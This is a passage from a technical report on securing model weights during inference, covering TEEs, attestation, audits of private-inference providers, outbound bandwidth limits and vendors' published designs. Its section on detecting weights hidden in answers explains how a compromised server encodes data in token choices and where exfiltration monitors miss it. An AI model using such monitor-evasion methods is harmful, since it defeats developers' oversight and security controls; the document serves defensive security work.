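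He estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year, or roughly 2% each if they decide independently. Another commenter noted that an attack doesn't require a dishonest executive, because criminal groups often break in by taking over an insider's account. If the exclusion covers a large share of the people with technical access, Anthropic's promise of protection against criminals, who are in scope, is also doubtful.

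Anthropic has since replaced the policy with version 3.0. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the new version still commits the company to at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Who counts as an insider therefore still affects what Anthropic has promised, but it does not affect how components are classified. A technician who can read a host's memory is an indirect holder whatever a policy calls them, so an engineer should list the cloud's staff by what they can access.

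### Proprietary weights on a customer's premises

A customer that runs the model in its own building takes over the cloud's role, usually with less outside scrutiny. Its staff can open a server and study it for months. A cloud that stole weights would risk its business with every other model developer, whereas a customer that did so might lose only one supplier. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention a similar case, in which a developer shortens response times by placing its model with edge providers, companies whose machines are closer to users.

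Suppose the example's developer keeps its own 50 hosts in one building, and ten customers each install two hosts in their own buildings. Plaintext weights would then be on 70 hosts instead of 50, and in eleven buildings instead of one. The developer can't post a guard in the customers' buildings. It has to rely on the key-release policy and on TEEs whose makers don't claim to protect against physical attacks, so it could not claim SL4 for those 20 hosts. It could instead offer these customers a less valuable model, or arrange for a third party that both sides trust to house the machines.

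A customer may also distrust the developer, worrying that it can still alter a model after deploying it. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and in the litigation that followed, the US government argued that the company could alter its models.

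## Checking the running system and limiting what can leave it

The classes in the example deployment come from diagrams, settings and providers' descriptions, and the running system may not match them. An engineer might widen a permission during an outage and forget to narrow it again, or a test server might start receiving customers' traffic. The developer therefore has to check the live system, and also needs a defence in case the checks miss something and an attacker takes over a machine that holds weights.

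### Testing what each component can reach

The engineer starts by listing the permissions in force. These should come from the systems that enforce them, such as the KMS, the cloud account and Kubernetes, because configuration files leave out changes made by hand. The engineer then replaces each group with its members and repeats the four-step classification. If a component's class differs from the one on the diagram, either the diagram or the permission is wrong.

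A list of permissions doesn't show flaws in the software that enforces them, so the engineer should also try to obtain the weights from within each component that shouldn't have access to them. Testing with a decoy model, which has the same file format as the real one but contains random numbers and has its own key, ensures that a successful attempt exposes nothing sensitive.

| Where the test starts | What the engineer tries | Correct result |
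|---|---|---|
| Front end | Opening the weight files, asking the KMS for the decoy's key, calling the model server's control routes | All three fail |
| Log store | Using any credentials found in the logs | None of them works |
| Host administrator's account | Searching memory, disks and crash dumps for a sequence of bytes from the decoy | No match |
| Weight storage | Altering one file, then starting a host | The host rejects the file |
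| Cluster administrator's account | Starting the approved image with development mode on | The KMS withholds the key |

A match of 32 consecutive bytes is enough to rule out coincidence. The engineer should search for several 32-byte sequences, because dividing the matrices among eight accelerators may split one of the sequences.

Each test also needs a control. A request to the KMS with a misspelled key name fails for everyone, so a refusal at the front end is weak evidence that access is restricted unless the same request succeeds from an approved model server.

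The test results go out of date with the next change to the system. A new vLLM version can add control routes, and a new monitoring agent can have administrator rights. The developer can run the tests automatically after every deployment, and also once a day to catch changes made outside a deployment.

### Comparing measurements with approved builds

If the hosts use TEEs, the engineer can also use hardware attestation to check that they are running the image the developer approved. The engineer builds the image independently from the reviewed source, calculates its measurements and checks that every running host attests the same values. The check fails if any host that serves customers is missing from the attestation records, even if all the others match.

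A matching measurement verifies only what the hardware measured. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the security company's review of a WhatsApp feature that processes encrypted messages in TEEs. The reviewers found several flaws that compromised users' privacy, all of which Meta fixed. The reviewers warn that any unmeasured input or missing check can become a vulnerability. An engineer should therefore list the inputs that can change without changing the measurements, such as environment variables, mounted volumes and replies from outside services.

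Some measurements can't be reproduced by anyone outside the cloud provider. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Google builds the firmware for its confidential VMs from its own version of a public project, with proprietary tools. A developer who rents those VMs can check that the firmware's measurement hasn't changed, but not which source code the firmware was built from.

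Attestation also doesn't show where a machine is. Phala (2025), a company that rents out confidential VMs, acknowledged this after researchers published the TEE.fail attack, but maintained that its own customers were safe. To check location, the engineer can compare the chip identities in the attestations with an inventory of the machines in the building.

The program that checks the evidence also needs testing. *Is private inference real yet?*, a registry that checks several private inference services every day, found that Phala's verifier decoded signed statements from Nvidia and Intel without checking the signatures. Such a verifier would accept genuine machines but might also accept forged ones. Submitting a statement with a damaged signature would expose the problem in seconds.

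### The Phala breach

In November 2026 Phala reported a breach of its private inference service, which runs models only in TEEs. According to Phala's incident report, which Miller cites, the attacker got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE and reached a server in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE's protection. Miller connects the breach with the canary tokens that Dragos had planted in prompts, and concludes that a properly used TEE should have stopped the attack.

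Engineers had warned about similar problems. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had reported that Phala's production traffic was passing through software left in a development bypass mode. When the registry found in May that the operator had SSH access, it noted that switching to the production version of the operating system would remove that access, and that nobody had switched. The SSH access and the bypass mode in November may have been separate faults, but both were development settings on machines that served customers.

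Phala had an unrelated incident in between. Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) explains that on 1 June an attacker used a flaw in the company's management API to change other customers' confidential VMs. According to Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026), the attacker added a start-up script that may have read decrypted environment variables, where customers often keep passwords. Phala fixed the flaw, reversed the changes and told the affected customers to replace their secrets. The altered VMs apparently still received those secrets, so their release can't have required the start-up script to be unchanged. In the example deployment's terms, the management API was an indirect holder.

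Phala seems to have lost most of its private inference business because of the November breach. Miller found that OpenRouter had been sending it 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, most of Phala's traffic, and sent nothing after 11 November. OpenRouter lists Phala's incident report among the announcements it received from providers. But as of 1 December, it had not named the three providers it removed, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Miller inferred that Phala was one of them from a social media post and the traffic figures.

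Two of the tests above might have caught the problem. A search for hosts that served customers without a valid attestation should have found the server in bypass mode, and a list of permissions should have included whatever let the dashboard reach it. A router can also enforce attestation continuously by refusing to forward requests to any server without a recent one. The models the registry listed for Phala were open, so their weights were not secret. But a proprietary model on a server in bypass mode would have had no more protection from the host than on an ordinary machine.

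Canary tokens can also help an operator locate a leak. In the largest breach that Dragos found, at an unnamed provider, the stolen requests included some that the provider had rejected before any model ran. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) explains that the attacker must therefore have been copying traffic where it first arrived. An operator can test for this by sending one decoy password in a request that the gateway rejects, another in a request that the safety classifiers block and a third in a request that reaches the model. If someone uses only the third, the leak is probably in the later stages.

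### What outside auditors found and missed

Private inference companies publish their source code and attestations so that outsiders can check them. Public logs preserve the evidence, so an auditor can later establish what ran on a given day. The problems at Phala, NEAR AI and Venice give some idea of how well this works.

| Problem | Could outsiders see it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SSH access at Phala | Yes, in the measured start-up script | The registry reported it in May |
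| NEAR AI answering with a different model from the one requested | Yes, in the attested model name | An automatic check caught it in May |
| No password on NEAR AI's control routes | Yes, in the public configuration | The company teemoon recorded it in August |
| Flaw in NEAR AI's proxy | Only by analysing how the code behaved | An attacker used it in November |
| Answer key outside Venice's encryption | Yes, in public code and documentation | Four volunteer reviews missed it before another researcher found it |
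| Phala's monitoring dashboard | No, it was outside the TEE | An attacker used it in November |

The auditors did best with settings they could look up. Since July, teemoon had reviewed all of the dozens of images NEAR AI released, but finding the rest of the attack required working out what an outsider's request could do after passing through two programs.

In Venice's case, the reviewers had looked at the right code. KTibow, the researcher who found the flaw, studies which companies really serve the models that resellers offer, and so may have paid more attention to what Venice's own server could change. The flaw also shows that passing automatic checks can mean little. In one snapshot of the registry, a Venice model was the only one of 22 entries to pass every automatic check that applied to it.

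According to the registry, its automatic checks are not sufficient. They don't cover who controls the KMS, who can approve an update or whether anyone can reproduce the build. In May, the registry gave NEAR AI one of its better verdicts for customers who used a particular client program. Six months later, the attacker got in through approved code. A failed check doesn't prove a fault either, since many entries failed only because the service didn't respond.

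Most of this work is voluntary. Miller knows of no bug bounty that covers these providers. The one professional audit he mentions, zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack*, covers the software that NEAR AI and Phala use to start confidential VMs and obtain keys inside them. dstack does not include the model server or the proxy that NEAR AI's attacker used. A developer with a valuable model should pay for a review of the whole path, including the dashboards and management tools outside the TEE.

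### How long a terabyte takes to leave

Suppose the checks fail and an attacker can run code on a model server. The plaintext weights are then within reach, and the remaining obstacle is their size. The time needed to send them out is

t = 8S/R

where S is the size in bytes and R is the outbound limit in bits per second. For the example's one-terabyte model, a limit of 100 megabits per second gives 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. At one megabit per second it takes 93 days.

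The limit on outgoing data has to allow the traffic customers need, but text is small. If a host produces at most 20,000 tokens per second and each token takes four bytes, its answers total 80 kilobytes per second. An attacker limited to that rate would need 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days, to send one terabyte. Real messages also contain formatting and encryption data, so the limit would have to be higher, and doubling it would halve the time.

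The developer can improve the limit by tying it to actual demand. If a host finishes an average of one 1,000-token answer per second, its customers receive about four kilobytes per second. Moving a terabyte at that rate would take nearly eight years. A front end that counts tokens could raise an alarm when a host sends much more data than its answers account for.

The limit has to be enforced outside the host, for example by a network switch, because an attacker who controls the host can change the host's settings. It applies only to outgoing traffic, so hosts can still download encrypted weights at full speed. But it rules out copying weights from one running server to another unless the operator exempts that traffic, which would also give the attacker a fast route.

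In May 2025 Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" around the environments that hold its model weights. Its security systems monitor for unusual bandwidth use and can block suspicious traffic. The company eventually wants limits so low that an attacker would struggle to remove the weights before being detected, even after compromising much of the rest of its systems. It added that setting the limits had forced it to find out how data leaves its internal systems. The announcement contains no figures, so outsiders can't calculate how long the limits would delay a theft.

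### What shortens the time

The figure of 145 days assumes that the attacker wants every byte and has one host with one way out.

| Attacker's situation | Data to move | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One host, full model | 1 TB | 145 days |
| Weights rounded from eight bits to four | 500 GB | 72 days |
| Only the share on one decode host | 151 GB | 22 days |
| All 50 hosts, each sending a different part | 1 TB | 2.9 days |
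| Another machine with a limit of 100 megabits per second | 1 TB | 22 hours |
| Only the key, with the encrypted weights already stolen | 32 bytes | Under a millisecond |

Rounding usually makes a model slightly worse, which a thief may accept. Attacking many hosts at once helps the thief much more, and someone who controls the software that all 50 hosts run can do it with a single change. A limit for the whole fleet wouldn't help the defender, because it would have to allow the four megabytes per second that 50 busy hosts need for their answers alone.

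Other network paths are a common weakness. Hosts may send logs, crash dumps and backups to machines with looser limits, and the links between accelerator hosts are fast enough to carry a terabyte in under a minute. An operator should therefore measure outgoing data against the limit at the point where it leaves the whole protected network, and block every destination that the hosts don't need.

Limiting bandwidth doesn't protect the 32-byte data key either, because the key is so small. The model server can erase the key after loading the weights, but an attacker inside the approved VM could request it again, since the VM would still pass attestation. The KMS can reduce this risk by releasing the key only once each time a VM starts and raising an alarm if it receives a second request.

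Answers go to customers, so a server that sent weights instead would cause complaints within minutes. The attacker would therefore have to hide the weights in believable text and then collect that text, either by controlling a gateway or log store or by being a customer. At the rate above, a customer who receives 1% of one host's output would need about 40 years to collect the weights.

### Detecting weights hidden in answers

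A compromised server can hide data in ordinary text because a model can often continue a sentence in several reasonable ways. If "big" and "large" would both do, the server can output "big" for a 0 and "large" for a 1. Filters that look for strange text won't detect this, because both answers read normally.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose detecting exfiltration by repeating the calculation on a separate, trusted server. Models choose words partly at random, but the random numbers come from a seed, so a trusted server with the same seed can reproduce them. In one common method, the server adds a random offset to each token's score and picks the highest total. If "big" scores 2.00 and "large" 1.90, and the seed gives offsets of 0.10 and 0.50, the totals are 2.10 and 2.40. An honest server must therefore output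 "large", and the trusted server would detect a mismatch if the output were "big".

Different machines round numbers slightly differently, so honest servers sometimes disagree when two totals are almost equal. Rinberg and colleagues measured how much disagreement is normal and estimated how much data an attacker could hide within it. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters, it was under 0.5% of the original amount. They calculate that stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. (They assume "1000Gb" of traffic a day, which has to mean gigabytes for the one-day figure to work.)

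The paper gives the false-positive rate as under 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. If the rate applies to single tokens, a host that emits 20,000 tokens per second would trigger up to 200 false flags per second at 1% and two per second at 0.01%. Staff could not investigate each flag at either rate.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, address this by combining evidence from many answers. They first record how often honest answers contain a mismatch that rounding doesn't easily explain. The monitor then starts with a score of 1 and, after each answer, multiplies it by

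1 + λ(A − q)

Here A is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if not, q is a cautious estimate of the honest rate, and λ is a stake that the monitor sets from earlier answers. With q = 0.1 and the maximum stake of 5, a mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5 and an answer without one halves it. Honest traffic therefore tends to keep the score low, and a steady excess of mismatches makes it grow quickly. The monitor keeps seven scores, for mismatches of different sizes, and raises an alarm when their average reaches 200. The chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 1%.

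That guarantee holds only while the prompts, the model and the software resemble those used for calibration. The developer would have to recalibrate after each update, and an attacker who can choose prompts might invalidate the guarantee.

The evaluation used two attackers and four models. The monitor always caught the attacker that didn't know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers. The other attacker knew the seed and hid data only where two totals were nearly equal. The monitor caught it on Qwen3-32B at 0.026 bits per token, but never within 250 answers on Qwen3-30B-A3B at 0.030 bits per token. The attacker that knows the seed is more realistic, because a compromised server normally needs the seed to choose tokens. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, as are many of the largest models, but four models are too few to show that the architecture caused the missed detections.

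Even the undetected attack is too slow to steal a large model. At 0.030 bits per token, one terabyte would take about 420 years to leak from one busy host and more than eight years from all 50. But a 256-bit key would fit in about nine answers of 1,000 tokens. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues likewise conclude that their method can slow bulk theft but can't prevent the loss of small secrets.

The trusted server must also hold the weights, because it repeats the model's calculation. It can check all the tokens of a finished answer at once, which Rinberg and colleagues put at three to ten times faster than generating them. Checking every answer in the example deployment might take 5 to 17 more hosts, and checking a random sample would take fewer. These hosts only have to report whether an answer passed, so the developer can limit their outbound traffic to a few bytes per answer.

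## What frontier developers have published about their inference security

The developer in the example can run all of these tests on its own hosts. Customers and regulators usually can't, so they depend on what developers publish. Six questions help to compare those publications:

- Which components hold plaintext weights?
- Does the design trust the owner of the machines?
- Where are the keys?
- Can outsiders check the running code?
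- Can the developer read prompts?
- Does the system exist yet?

Most of the published answers concern prompts, because developers built these systems mainly to assure customers that nobody reads their text.

### OpenAI

In May 2024, OpenAI published six security measures that it thought advanced AI would need. The first was trusted computing for accelerators, which would keep weights encrypted until they reached an accelerator and allow only accelerators belonging to authorised parties to decrypt them. OpenAI presented this as a goal for the industry, not as something it already did.

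A second post, in June 2024, described OpenAI's research clusters, which ran Kubernetes on Microsoft's Azure. At least two people had to approve access to stored research weights, and the clusters could connect only to internet destinations on an approved list. The post did not cover the servers that handle customer requests.

OpenAI describes its inference servers only briefly, saying that they run on "trusted cloud providers" with encryption in transit and at rest and strict access controls. The cloud provider is therefore inside the trust boundary, and neither kind of encryption protects the weights while they are in use. According to OpenAI's API documentation, the network company Cloudflare terminates the TLS connection for requests to OpenAI's US and EU addresses, so Cloudflare sees tokens but does not hold the weights.

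OpenAI's announcements since August 2026 have been about customers' text. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), which looks for misuse across related requests. Some misuse is visible only when requests are compared, which a provider can't do if it deletes each one. PSP keeps the text in the customer's own storage, or at OpenAI under a key the customer controls. The table shows the settings OpenAI now documents.

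| Setting | Where the text stays | Whether OpenAI's staff can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Default | OpenAI's abuse logs, usually for up to 30 days | No general exclusion |
| Zero data retention (ZDR) | Not in abuse logs | No |
| ZDR with PSP | Customer's storage | No, they see only an alert's category and severity |
| Private Retention with PSP | Encrypted logs at OpenAI | Only if the law requires it |
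| Safety Retention | OpenAI, for requests that its classifiers flag | Yes |

Even with ZDR, OpenAI keeps images that might show child sexual abuse and has people review them. With written notice, it may also withdraw ZDR from a customer for particular models and apply one of the last two settings instead.

These settings govern storage and review, so the text is still readable on the servers that process it. PSP also needs a program that reads the text to judge it. OpenAI's staff have no copy of the customer's key, but anyone who could change that program might be able to read what it decrypts. Miller lists OpenAI's white paper on PSP among the forerunners of its private inference.

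On 25 November 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that a small group of customers was testing Private Inference. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), Private Inference uses confidential computing to isolate customers' data while the model runs, and OpenAI lists it as an alpha product without a price. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that OpenAI is adding confidential computing capacity but has not set a date for general release. In a job advertisement, OpenAI describes the aim as keeping users' data private "even from OpenAI".

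The announcement included no commitment about weights. If the whole model server runs inside attested hardware, the host may also lose access to the weights, depending on how they are loaded into that hardware and who can release the key that decrypts them.

### Anthropic

Anthropic has published a list of its security measures and a separate design for confidential inference. When it activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it reported more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to model weights, a restriction on which programs could run on staff computers, and the bandwidth limits described earlier. The list covers how Anthropic protects its weights in general, but not which servers hold them or which cloud employees could reach them.

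The design was a joint project with Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, and had two aims: protecting the weights and keeping users' data private. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, a post that accompanied the 2025 paper, describes how a request would travel:

1. The API server decrypts the prompt, turns it into tokens and encrypts it again.
2. The inference server receives the encrypted request and passes it to a small program called the loader, which runs in a separate VM.
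3. The loader decrypts the request and has the accelerator run the model. It accepts only programs signed by a build server, which requires several engineers to review the code.
4. The loader encrypts the answer and returns it through the API server.

A keyserver releases the decryption keys only after checking the loader's attestation. The attestation comes from a trusted platform module (TPM), a security component that records the software a machine loads at startup.

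Most of the inference server's code is outside the boundary, whereas Nvidia's two linked TEEs put all of it inside. Under the rule used for the example, the components would have these classes:

| Component | Class |
|---|---|
| API server | Token-only component |
| Most of the inference server | Ciphertext carrier |
| Loader and accelerators | Weight holder |
| Keyserver, build server | Indirect holder |
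| Cloud provider's hypervisor | Weight holder |

An attacker who exploited a flaw in the main server, as happened at NEAR AI, would get only ciphertext and the ability to call signed programs. To get the weights, the attacker would also need to exploit a flaw in the loader or in one of those programs.

The hypervisor counts as a weight holder because the design in the post does not protect the weights from it. Anthropic wrote that sharing a host's encrypted memory with an accelerator was not yet well established, so for the time being it would rely on its compute providers for hypervisor and physical security. The TPM may also depend on the provider, because in a rented VM it is often software that the provider runs. A dishonest provider could then falsify the attestation.

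Anthropic called the post a sketch of early research. It said it was working on its own system based on the design, but that it was too soon to predict what it would build. *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open system for confidential inference, describes the Anthropic paper as a high-level overview with no implementation that others can deploy. Neither document is evidence of how Claude runs today.

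Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that business customers had to let Anthropic keep their text for 30 days to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that keeps the text in the customer's own cloud account under the customer's key. Automated monitoring sends its findings directly to the customer, and Anthropic's staff do not review the text. 凤凰网 reported in November that Anthropic was introducing the system in stages. Like PSP, the system controls who can read stored text but does not protect the weights.

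### Apple, Google, Meta and Cohere

*Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that Apple, Google and Meta all have confidential inference systems in production.

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute, which runs on servers with Apple's own chips, in June 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. A user's device encrypts each request to servers whose attested software appears in a public log. Apple's administrators can't log in to those servers remotely. Apple publishes the software image of every production release and the source code of some components. Researchers can run a release on a Mac with demonstration models, so Apple doesn't have to give them its production weights.

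Apple also takes physical attacks more seriously than most developers. It photographs each server's components at high resolution before sealing the server, and fits a tamper switch. However, Apple designs the chips, writes the software and runs the servers, so a user who distrusts the company as a whole has no other company's hardware to rely on.

Google introduced Private AI Compute in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on Google's accelerators in a protected environment that Google says its own staff can't access. NCC Group, which had reviewed AWS's Nitro, also reviewed this system, but other outsiders can check much less of it than of Apple's system. In June 2026 *OpenPcc* described Google's assurances as difficult to verify, because the implementation is closed-source and Google provides no binary to inspect.

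Meta's Private Processing lets WhatsApp users apply AI to encrypted messages, for example to summarise unread ones. It uses confidential VMs and Nvidia accelerators in confidential mode, and an outside company keeps a log of the approved software. Trail of Bits reviewed this system.

Researchers have since questioned how clients verify such systems. Attested TLS combines attestation with an encrypted connection, so that a client knows which software will receive its data. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection. None prevented an attacker from diverting a client to a compromised machine, so that the client checked a legitimate server but encrypted its data to a malicious one. The problem affects Meta's system.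 A KMS that relied on the same protocol might send a model's key to the wrong machine, which is another reason to check the identity of the individual chip.

Cohere gives the fullest list of what a customer must trust in Model Vault Encrypted. The list includes the processor and accelerator, Intel's attestation service, the build pipeline and the software inside the VM. Cohere says this software is open-source and its builds are reproducible, but some of the firmware beneath it is closed. The company lists itself and the cloud provider among the parties customers need not trust.

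Cohere's security page also lists the model provider among the parties that might read prompts in an ordinary service. In this threat model, the company that supplies the weights is a potential attacker, and the page contains no commitment to protect that company's weights.

### The answers side by side

The table covers what each publication describes. "Not announced" means that OpenAI's November announcement left the point open.

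| System | Plaintext weights | Trust in the machines' owner | Key to customers' text | Outside checks of the code | Prompts hidden from the developer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ordinary API | Model servers at cloud providers | Full | At the TLS endpoint, in some cases Cloudflare | None | No | Running |
| OpenAI's Private Inference | Not announced | Meant to be limited | Not announced | Promised | Yes | Test with a few customers |
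| Anthropic's confidential inference | Loader and accelerators | Needed for the hypervisor and building | Released by a keyserver | Under consideration | Depends on the API server | Research design |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Apple's servers | Needed for the chips, not for administrators | Inside each server | Published images, some source code | Yes | Running |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Google's accelerators | Needed for the chips, not for administrators | Inside the protected environment | NCC Group's review | Yes | Running |
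| Meta's Private Processing | Confidential VM and accelerators | Limited to physical security | Inside the confidential VM | Public log, Trail of Bits' review | Yes | Running |
| Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted | TEE | Limited to physical security | Inside the TEE | Open-source code, closed firmware | Yes | Offered to customers |

The LessWrong essay does not list xAI or any Chinese developer among the companies with production systems. This is weak evidence that they have none, and a customer should ask them the same six questions. Chinese developers that release their weights do not need to keep those weights secret, but they still need to keep prompts private. DeepSeek has also disclosed how many accelerators share one copy of its model, which the publications above leave out.

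### When hiding prompts also protects the weights

A TEE that hides prompts from the host can hide the weights as well, since both are in the same memory. Whether it does depends on conditions that a system designed for prompts can ignore:

- The weights must reach the TEE encrypted, and nobody may leave a plaintext copy outside.
- The KMS must release their key only to approved code.
- No one person may be able to approve new code alone.
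- The approved code must not be able to output weights.

The developer in the example could run all 50 model servers in confidential VMs but keep the weights unencrypted on a shared file server. The host's administrator couldn't read any prompts, and every customer's attestation check would succeed, but the file server's administrator could copy the whole model. The company would still be keeping its promise to customers about text.

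Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes a project with Tinfoil, a confidential computing community, for cases where both customers' sensitive data and developers' proprietary models need protection. In such cases the developer needs its own checks, because a customer's client verifies only that the software will protect the customer.

A break-in at a single host also exposes more of the model than of users' requests. Apple tries to prevent an attacker from steering a particular user's requests to a compromised server. If the router in the example chose among the 50 hosts at random, an attacker on one of them would see 2% of requests, and a user who sent ten requests would have an 18% chance of exposing at least one (1 − 0.98¹⁰). The same attacker would get all the weights, because every host has a full copy of the model. Spreading requests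 across hosts therefore doesn't protect the weights, and protection that is good enough for prompts may be too weak for a valuable model.

Privacy can make the weights harder to defend. An operator that can't read answers can't check them for hidden weights unless the checking server is also inside a TEE. Some designs hide who sent each request, which makes it harder to notice an account that is collecting answers to train an imitation of the model.

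In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, an abstract for a USENIX conference talk, Tetali of OpenAI argues that safety doesn't require broad access to users' data, and that confidential computing and attestation can support both strong safety checks and privacy. Anthropic similarly suggests that its loader could refuse to run the model without a safety classifier's signature and could limit outgoing data. These measures would let the operator enforce rules on text it can't see, but it would have to get the rules right in advance, because its staff couldn't read the text to find out what they missed.

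Some critics doubt that these systems can protect even the prompts. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), writing for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, contrast TEEs with end-to-end encryption, which mathematically guarantees that a messaging company can't read users' messages. They are less worried about AI that runs entirely on the user's device. The LessWrong essay is more favourable to TEEs but agrees that their guarantees are weaker than those of end-to-end encryption. Users still have to trust the hardware maker, outside network operators and abuse monitoring systems.

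The essay also gives protecting user chats from court orders as a reason to want the technology anyway. In a copyright case brought by the New York Times, OpenAI had to produce 20 million user chats. A company that stores chats it can read can't keep them private if a court orders it to produce them. If its system stores nothing, or only text encrypted with a key the company doesn't have, the company has far less to hand over.

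### Whether publishing helps defenders or attackers

Publication lets outsiders find mistakes that the developer missed. Volunteers spotted the SSH access at Phala and the missing password at NEAR AI because both companies had published the relevant files. Outsiders can usually test only how a closed system responds to requests. According to Miller, providers that use TEEs handle at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that pass through OpenRouter each day, so customers can check very little of what runs there.

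Publication also makes developers' security promises easier to enforce. A published list of the roles that can reach Claude's weights would have settled much of the dispute over whether a cloud provider's staff count as insiders. Regulation may lead developers to publish more of this information. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its regulatory obligations and documents its processes for managing systemic risk.

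Publishing also helps hardware makers, who can't build the features developers need without knowing what is missing. OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in 2025 both used their posts to ask for better protection in accelerators.

The argument against publishing is that attackers can read the same files. No public evidence shows that NEAR AI's attacker used the company's configuration files or the volunteers' notes on them, but both would have saved the attacker some searching. Attestation can also reveal which software version a server runs, and therefore which known flaws its operator has not yet fixed.

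Keeping a system's design secret protects the weights less than it seems to. An attacker who gets inside can read the configuration, and a state agency may be able to recruit an employee who knows the design. Cryptographers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the enemy knows everything about a system except the key. If describing a boundary is enough to defeat it, the boundary is probably too weak to protect valuable weights.

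The better argument for secrecy concerns details an attacker could act on, such as the addresses of machines that hold weights, the names of people who can approve a release, the thresholds that trigger alarms and unfixed flaws. Outsiders can judge a design without these details, but they need to know the classes of components, which parties the design trusts, how many approvals a new image requires and which parts are already in use. A developer could publish that information and let an independent reviewer examine the rest under a confidentiality agreement. The reviewer should publish what the review covered, because NCC Group's reservations about its work on Nitro were easy to overlook once others began to cite it.
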